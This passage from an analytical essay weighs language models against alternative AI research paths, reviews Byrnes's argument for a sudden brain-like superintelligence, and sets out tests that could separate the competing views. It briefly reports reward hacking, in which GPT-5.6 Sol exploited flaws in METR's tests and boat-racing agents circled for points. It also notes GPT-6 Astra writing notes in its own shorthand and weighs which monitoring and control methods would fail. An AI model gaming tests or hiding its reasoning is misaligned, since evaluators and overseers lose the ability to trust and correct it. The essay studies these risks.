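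It is too early to settle the matter, because a concept's worth becomes clear through later use. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a Fields medallist, calls it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and says that no human fully understands it yet. A proof of that length must contain many intermediate definitions, and some of them might prove useful elsewhere. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report of 4 December, outside researchers found that the model's mathematics in one of OpenAI's papers contained the solution to a harder problem than the one it was meant to solve. The harder problem concerned the size of the circuits needed for a computation.

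RL with verifiable rewards gives a model little reason to develop that kind of judgement. A checker rewards a definition only if it helps to prove the theorem at hand, so a definition that would make fifty later theorems easier gets no extra reward. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says he often finds it much harder to come up with the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. Developers could try to reward this judgement directly, for instance by measuring how much a proposed lemma helps on problems the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's model may have begun to choose its own questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

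## Does the focus on language models leave other routes unwatched?

Researchers can converge on a method that isn't the best one. If nine in ten of them worked on language models, most breakthroughs would probably come from language models even if another method had more potential. So a run of successes is weaker evidence for a method when nearly everyone is working on it. Yann LeCun thinks the field is neglecting a better route to intelligence. Steven Byrnes fears that somebody will find one while hardly any safety researchers are ready for it.

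### How concentrated the research is

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, made an early attempt to measure this. They sorted AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means less diversity. Ten equal topics give a total of 0.1. If one grows to 55% and the others shrink to 5% each, the total rises to 0.325, about the same as for three equal topics. On this kind of measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Research involving companies was narrower than the rest, though Stanford and MIT were also among the narrowest organisations.

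In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. Reinforcement learning (RL) grew from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but its share hardly changed, from 5.6% to 6.1%. World models had only 40 papers in 2025, though that was four times as many as the year before. Language models evidently haven't driven out RL, but some of the RL papers are about training language models, so the count doesn't measure how many people work on RL as Sutton and Silver imagine it.

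The share of papers about language models varies widely by conference. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched titles and abstracts for 90 keywords associated with language models. At least one keyword appeared in 81% of the 2024 papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, but in only 30% of those at ICLR, which covers machine learning in general. A paper about language models also doesn't necessarily endorse them. By early 2025, over 30% of such papers discussed the models' limitations, most often in reasoning.

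In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues compared the wording of pairs of papers from the same year. In computer science, pairs have become steadily more alike since 2015, while physics and mathematics have barely changed. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. AI research itself may not have narrowed. If AI grew from 30% to 60% of computer science, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, so the average pair would look more alike even if nothing had changed within AI.

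Computer vision has also grown quickly. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2022–2024 with the three years before and finds that seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in vision. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, including offline RL, in which a system learns from recorded experience. By these counts, the field has one very large topic and several other busy ones. But a small university study and an enormous training run each count as one paper, so the counts probably understate how concentrated the largest experiments are.

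### Money for the alternatives

Investors have put substantial sums into other approaches, according to Transformer and, for AMI Labs, Observer.

| Company | Approach | Reported funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate 3D scenes | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL without human data | over $1 billion |
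| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million |

That comes to about $3.4 billion. LeCun mentions hundreds of billions for language models. Even if that were only $200 billion, the five start-ups would have less than 2% as much. The comparison is rough, because the data centres that companies build for language models can also train other neural networks. And World Labs uses transformers, so not all of the $3.4 billion is for alternatives to the technology behind language models.

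Large laboratories also fund alternatives. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models to simulate the world, and Microsoft is working on models that generate video-game environments. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

This support can be fragile. AMI Labs began as a project inside Meta, with backing from Mark Zuckerberg. But the environment became less favourable once Meta prioritised catching up with its competitors, according to Observer, and LeCun left. Still, Meta later published RoboJEPA without him, and investors valued his new company at $3.5 billion although it had no plans for revenue.

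### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. Deep learning is the standard example. Klinger and colleagues explain that researchers had introduced many of its main ideas by the 1980s but couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Graphics processors, which helped make this possible, had been developed for video games. Early successes then attracted money for more data and computers, which made further successes easier.

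Suppose method A needs 1,000 units of arithmetic to solve a problem and method B needs 100. Method A consists of large multiplications that use 40% of a chip's capacity. Method B jumps between many small steps and uses 2%. Then A takes 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 units of time, while B takes 100/0.02 = 5,000. B does a tenth of the arithmetic but takes twice as long, so anyone comparing the two on that chip would probably choose A.

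Program search could be in the same position as method B, because it takes many small branching steps. The hardware lottery is a much worse explanation for the modest results of JEPA and pure RL so far, because both use neural networks that run on the same chips as language models.

### The charge of monoculture

At a conference in June 2026, LeCun said that much of Silicon Valley had become "LLM-pilled", creating a "monoculture" of systems that are powerful in some areas but fundamentally limited. He has a rival company to promote, but an economic argument also supports his complaint and doesn't depend on his views about language models. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when everyone would be better off if some of them kept working on an alternative. One more team working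 on language models may mostly find things that other teams would have found anyway, while a team that took up a neglected method might give the whole field something to fall back on but would receive only a small part of the benefit.

The usual reply is that researchers move to whatever gets results. Language models went from a minor topic to the largest one at the five conferences in about three years, which suggests that researchers can change direction quickly. They would presumably do so again if a JEPA started to outperform language models at office work.

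That is a good reply to the claim that the field is stuck, but it doesn't help a method that needs years of support before it gives good results, as deep learning did. People who expect the methods to merge also have reason to care about this. AlphaGo could combine neural networks with tree search only because some researchers had kept working on each. LeCun's word "monoculture" is an exaggeration, since his own approach has a billion dollars behind it. Whether the alternatives get as much support as they deserve is much harder to say, because that depends on what they would achieve with more.

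### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a more alarming argument. ("Foom" is slang for an AI going very quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability.) He believes that language models will never be able to do some things, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, but that a very different learning algorithm will. He doesn't defend his claim about language models in this essay, so a reader who rejects it can treat the rest as an argument about what would follow if it were true.

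Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

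He also expects this algorithm to need very little computing power, and guesses that it could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed, which many universities could afford, could finish the training in 23 days.

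Byrnes's most unusual premise is that a brain-like system would be almost finished by the time it did anything impressive. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text, but he thinks that imitation also makes it hard to get far past what humans know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and for most of that time it would look worse than a language model. Byrnes guesses that once it did something impressive, superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and arrive within two years. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on language models.

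He says safety researchers readily agree that AI methods might change, then answer every other question as if they won't. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he had to scroll past 20 posts before finding one that neither concerned language models nor assumed they would keep scaling. That is an impression from one website, and nobody seems to have done a proper survey.

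### Objections to a sudden arrival

The brain shows that a general learning algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists disagree about what the layers of the cortex do and that simulations based on their theories are unimpressive. He gives a range of 5 to 25 years and adds that nobody knows.

Critics also ask why, with so much money at stake, nobody has found the algorithm already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple. Claude has since helped to produce a proof, but it runs to 17 million lines. Byrnes had expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine. If they can contribute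 this much, they might also help to find his algorithm, which would make his scenario more probable in one way. But the companies with the best models would then probably find it first, so it would be less of a surprise.

Some commenters on the essay doubt that AI researchers have much left to learn from the cortex. One quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter notes that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. But developers train those designs to predict text too, so their performance is little evidence about an algorithm that learns in another way.

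In the most detailed reply, a commenter whom others address as Ryan expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times more computation than the brain. Companies with large data centres could run it long before anyone had a version for a gaming computer. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from ordinary human play to the top. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's results that going from a skilled player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it first appeared.

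Byrnes accepts that there will be weaker versions of the new method but thinks few people will notice them, because language models will be better at everything those versions can do. This is plausible for the public and investors, but less so for researchers who work on the method and would see it improving on their own tests.

Ryan also argues that developers would probably combine an early version of the new method with a language model or train it partly on human text. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. AlphaGo Zero supports Byrnes, since it surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games. Outside board games, the record so far favours Ryan. AlphaProof began as a language model, and V-JEPA 2's encoder worked well when researchers attached it to one.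 If developers do combine the new method with language models, its progress will appear in products that safety researchers already study, and Byrnes's scenario will be much less sudden.

### Which safety methods would carry over

Much current safety work relies on features of language models that an agent trained mainly by reward might not have. The table's entries on testing and data centres are based on Byrnes, and the others follow from how the two kinds of system learn.

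| Safety method | What it relies on | With an agent trained mainly by reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting from human behaviour | Pretraining on human text | Not available |
| Reading the system's reasoning | Reasoning in words people understand | Available only if developers build it in |
| Probing the network's activity | Knowing what to look for | The technique carries over, but most past findings don't |
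| Testing before release | Abilities that stay the same afterwards | Unreliable if the agent keeps learning |
| Monitoring large data centres | Very large training runs | Little use if ten chips are enough |
| Isolating the system | Control over its computers and connections | Carries over, but is harder with a more capable agent |

Developers also hope AI will help with safety research. Byrnes is happy to take such help from language models. He doesn't expect it from brain-like systems, because he thinks any system good enough to contribute would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to make it safe.

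The first row of the table is the basis for a more favourable view of language models. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that these models might be safer than AI modelled on the brain, because they learn from an enormous sample of human thought and seem to pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. An agent that learns only from reward doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

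That advantage could shrink as RL makes up more of a language model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests much as those agents exploited the points system, and GPT-6 Astra writes some of its notes in its own shorthand. Research on badly chosen rewards would therefore be useful with either kind of system, and is probably the safest choice for anyone unsure whether Byrnes is right.

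Marblestone's view also suggests that the monoculture LeCun complains about might be good for safety, if it slows the search for better methods. LeCun wants more people to build alternatives to language models. Byrnes agrees with him that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, but hopes that people will keep failing to find the right one until they know how to make it safe, and he wants more people to prepare for it. He complains that researchers working on replacements describe their work with words like "controllability", which makes it sound like safety research.

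Publication records might give some warning, which would make preparation easier. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a simple alarm that flags new topics that are growing fast and have spread to at least three of the five conferences. It flagged 71 topics in 2022, and 19 of them had at least tripled by 2025. It missed 11 others that also tripled. Applied to 2025, it flags 126 topics, including world models, so it could help people track LeCun's route. It would help much less with the algorithm that Byrnes fears, which might go from obscurity to superintelligence in under two years, perhaps inside a group that publishes nothing. So Byrnes is already studying the brain, the only working example of such an algorithm that anyone can examine in advance.

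## Past predictions and the tests that would tell the views apart

Supporters of every research path have made predictions, and some can now be checked. The results are limited evidence for any one path, because most of the successful systems combine several methods and each side can credit its own. Tests on which the sides expect different results would provide better evidence.

### Predictions that have come due

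Picking out the worst forecasts would make either side look bad, so the table below includes a prediction only if outsiders can check it and either its date has passed or the event it was about has happened. Neither the sceptics about language models nor the optimists have only failures in the table.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chollet, October 2024 | Language models can't adapt to even slight novelty | OpenAI's o3 did so two months later | Wrong |
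| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Models will beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Its hardest tier lasted until September 2026 | Too early |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading | A false claim in 2025, real proofs in 2026 | Right at first, then wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within six months | Over 80% at his own company in May 2026 | Too early |
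| Alberto, July 2026 | Models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra did in September, with one of two harnesses | Mostly right |
| Chollet, 2024 | Program search guided by neural networks is the way to beat ARC | Reasoning models beat it | Disputed |

The last row, on an alternative path, was more a recommendation than a forecast, but few predictions about the alternatives have dates that have already passed. For example, LeCun hoped that researchers might be convinced of a good path within five years, a period that ends in 2031.

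This rule leaves out some of the most quoted statements. LeCun's remark that "just scaling" language models won't produce human-level AI has no date, and the leading companies have relied on more than scaling. Fortune also quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That has a date, but "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI forecasts, lists Elon Musk as predicting AGI by the end of 2026. People will probably disagree about whether he was right, because they disagree about what AGI is.

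Thane Ruthenis made the most detailed sceptical forecasts in the online essay *A Bear Case*. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, because he thought it was "not that difficult". He was too optimistic, at least about the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added later in 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared that tier saturated in September 2026.

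Ruthenis was more sceptical, predicting that reports of AI models innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025 fits this prediction very well. He complained that in one earlier case, scientists had chosen a problem because they already knew it had an easy answer, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's suggestions. The 2026 Erdős benchmark rules out most of this by using hard problems and automatic checking, and Astra still solved two of its 68 problems.

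Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. This forecast was about larger pretraining runs, but by the time GPT-5 came out, developers were getting much of their progress from RL, so it wasn't a clean test. His claim that RL "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" has no deadline, but METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks needing judgement supports it so far. He added that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold, but he never said what would count as solving it. Astra failed on nearly all the Erdős problems, while Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to know whether his exception applies.

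Amodei's prediction, by contrast, was right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after his deadline. Anthropic probably uses Claude more heavily than most companies do, so the share across all software is likely lower.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. That fits Alberto's correct prediction about a benchmark and Amodei's incorrect one about everyday work, though six predictions are far too few to establish the pattern.

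### What experts expect

Surveys include many more people, but their questions are seldom about the research paths. Critics of language models most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), which questioned 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered a question about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

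The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and "scaling up" covers less than what developers do, since they also look for new methods. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because they think AGI needs one more advance like the reasoning models of 2024, or because they think language models are worthless. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, therefore goes further than the question allows. The survey supports LeCun's sentence about "just" scaling but doesn't show that most researchers share his view that language models are a dead end.

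The sample was also unusual. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Those who answered the reasoning questions thought highly of older methods, since 62% of them estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. AAAI did this work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so many respondents may have had little experience with reasoning models.

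A newer survey asked about timing instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the June 2026 results of a standing panel called LEAP. Members estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median year was 2050. A member who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will refuse to call it that should give a later date. Such questions are also easy to misread. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after critics found that it had misinterpreted one.

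Small changes in the question can change a forecast more than new evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even with the same definition, the way the question was asked could change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

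Individual forecasts can also change direction quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the AI 2027 forecast, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to show whose judgement to trust. Even a correct date wouldn't identify the right research path, because AGI could arrive in 2035 through larger language models, a combined system or something else.

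### When every side can claim a success

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show the main difficulty in deciding between the views. A supporter of scaling can credit the trained model, a supporter of convergence can credit the RL and the harness, and Gary Marcus credits the symbols that Astra wrote. Each of them could have expected the results, so they are weak evidence for any one view over the others.

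Bayes' rule makes this exact. Take two views, A and B, that seem equally likely before a test. After a success, the probability of A is

P(A | success) = 0.5 × P(success | A) / [0.5 × P(success | A) + 0.5 × P(success | B)]

If A gives the success a 90% chance and B gives it 80%, this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. The success has barely changed anything. The same calculation with other numbers gives:

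| Chance of success if A is right | Chance of success if B is right | Belief in A after a success | Belief in A after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

About 15 independent successes like the one in the first row would shift belief as much as a single success like the one in the second. Results from successive models by the same few companies are not independent. A failure in the first row would be much more informative than a success, but companies are much less likely to publish failures.

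The third row matters when people change their account of what they expected after the event. Suppose supporters of B gave a success only a 30% chance. If it happens, belief in A should rise to 75%. But if they later remember giving it an 80% chance, and everyone accepts this, belief in A rises only to 53%. Most of the support that the success should have given A is lost, even if nobody lied. The obvious remedy is to write the probabilities down before the event.

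Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a new method. *From AGI to ASI* describes the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers on human data, fine-tuning them, and then keeping their weights fixed. It classes topics that a very large community already studies with frontier-scale models as evolutions of this paradigm, and RL-based pretraining or explicit world models as possible paradigm shifts. Under this scheme, which side gets credit for a method can depend on how many people work on it. If the largest companies all adopted explicit world models next year, LeCun's supporters would call it a paradigm shift, while supporters of language models could call it an evolution.

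Patel defends some changes of standard. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his idea of what such work requires had been too narrow. That is a reasonable lesson from a failed prediction, but a critic who finds a new missing ability after every success can never be proved wrong, so the new standard should come with a new forecast. Patel forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and their models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that the models won't have automated all knowledge work.

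A test can also come too late to be useful. When a reader of "A Bear Case" asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he referred to a list of achievements. Another commenter objected that a system able to do these things would practically be AGI already. Someone else replied that AI systems have passed most of the easier tests without becoming AGI, so there may be no warning until the last moment. That may be true of a single general test, but tests of particular disagreements can start much sooner.

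### Five tests that would separate the views

In the table, the scaling view is that larger language models with RL and test-time compute will be enough for general AI. The convergence view is that language models are essential but need other methods. The dead-end view is that general AI will come from a system without a language model at its centre. The entries are what each view most naturally implies, and individual supporters might disagree.

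| Test | Scaling view | Convergence view | Dead-end view | Closest result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the language model or the search, at equal compute | Only removing the language model does serious harm | Removing either does serious harm | Another kind of model can replace the language model | AlphaGo Zero without its search, at unequal compute |
| Learn a new job over weeks without engineers | Notes and long contexts are enough | Needs an added way of learning | Systems built on language models stop improving early | Learning a new game in one sitting, or two rare languages |
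| A robot learns a household task in hours | A large enough vision-language-action model succeeds | A language model plans and a world model controls | A world model succeeds first | V-JEPA 2 moving objects after 62 hours of robot video |
| Train without human data and match an agent trained with it | Fails outside games | Usually falls behind | Catches up and then overtakes | AlphaGo Zero, but only in Go |
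| Produce a new scientific concept that specialists adopt | Larger models will do it | Needs search or a better way to judge ideas | Language models don't do it | Claude's part in the Riemann proof, too recent to judge |

Nobody appears to have run any of these in full outside games.

A test that removes search from a combined system has to give the version without search the computation that search would have used. If the combined system uses 60 units on training and 40 on search, the version without search should get 100 units of training. Otherwise the test only confirms that more computation helps. AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped sharply without search, but that comparison doesn't meet this condition because the version without search got no extra training. In a reasoning model, the search may be part of the chain of thought, so cutting the chain short also removes computation.

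The compute used for pretraining is harder to allocate. Counting all of Astra's training compute against one puzzle would let a small program like AlexNot win easily, while ignoring pretraining would give the language model an enormous advantage. A fair comparison would use hundreds of very different tasks and count the training compute once. It would be extremely expensive, because somebody would have to train several systems on the scale of a leading model.

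**Learning a job.** Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this is a standard image-recognition problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that her laboratory can teach a person without building a separate training procedure for each small task. So the test should put a model in a real workplace for, say, eight weeks, with ordinary feedback from colleagues and no help from its developer. The researchers would then test it and a copy that had not worked there on new tasks from the same job. If the two did equally well, the model would have learned nothing useful.

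Anyone running such a test would have to decide in advance whether to test one copy of the AI or many. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that a company's AI agents could collect data, build their own training environments and update a shared model. If they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but had 10,000 copies, they would still learn ten times as fast. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. It also wouldn't help a single laboratory with unusual slides. Such a system might pass if no human engineers were involved, but its test would be easier than the one a person passes.

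Patel thinks the companies' spending suggests that models won't soon learn on the job. The companies pay for training environments in which models practise using web browsers and Excel, which he says would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills at work. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the many experts now writing examples for AI companies to the old expert systems, which were built by turning specialists' knowledge into rules. The comparison is good, but the spending is weak evidence. A company that expected human-like learning in two years would still need something to sell until then, and teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. Patel himself expects human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

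**Learning a household task.** Researchers would put a robot in a kitchen it has never seen, give it a few hours of practice or demonstrations, and ask it to load the dishwasher. A person should also try the task by operating the same robot by remote control. Patel notes that people learn to do useful work this way with very little training. If the person succeeds and the AI doesn't, the robot's hardware isn't to blame. V-JEPA 2 came fairly close to meeting this test's limit on data, but people gave it photographs of the intermediate steps, and its task of moving a cup was much simpler than loading a dishwasher.

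A success would separate the views only if researchers also compared different designs using the same amount of robot data. A language model connected to a JEPA might learn the task first, and supporters of each approach would then claim credit. Testing each part alone would show whether the combination was necessary.

**Training without human data.** AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human data. Researchers could test this approach more widely by giving two agents the same computation and environments, starting one from a pretrained language model and the other from random weights. Richard Sutton expects the agent without human data to start behind and overtake the other later, so the comparison has to run long enough to show whether it does.

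Language makes this difficult, because words are human data. An agent that has never seen language couldn't understand a request to draft a contract. The researchers could let it learn by talking to people, but those people would then be supplying human data. Alternatively, they could limit the test to work that needs no words, such as designing a circuit or controlling laboratory equipment. They would also have to ask how much human knowledge went into the simulated world. A simulator whose builders had worked out the important physics would give an agent much more help than the rules of Go do. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is the most obvious candidate to attempt such a test.

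**Producing a new concept.** A proof checker can't judge this test. A reasonable standard would be whether specialists unconnected to the AI's developer use the concept in their work on other problems. Researchers would also need to track a sample of new concepts from human papers for comparison, since most of those never catch on. They would have to record whether the AI or a person introduced each concept. For example, when Thomas Bloom restated one of Astra's proofs in terms of lattices, the more natural idea came from him.

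Even a clear standard would take years to apply. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations first appeared in print in 1846, so he would have failed a test that allowed only ten years.
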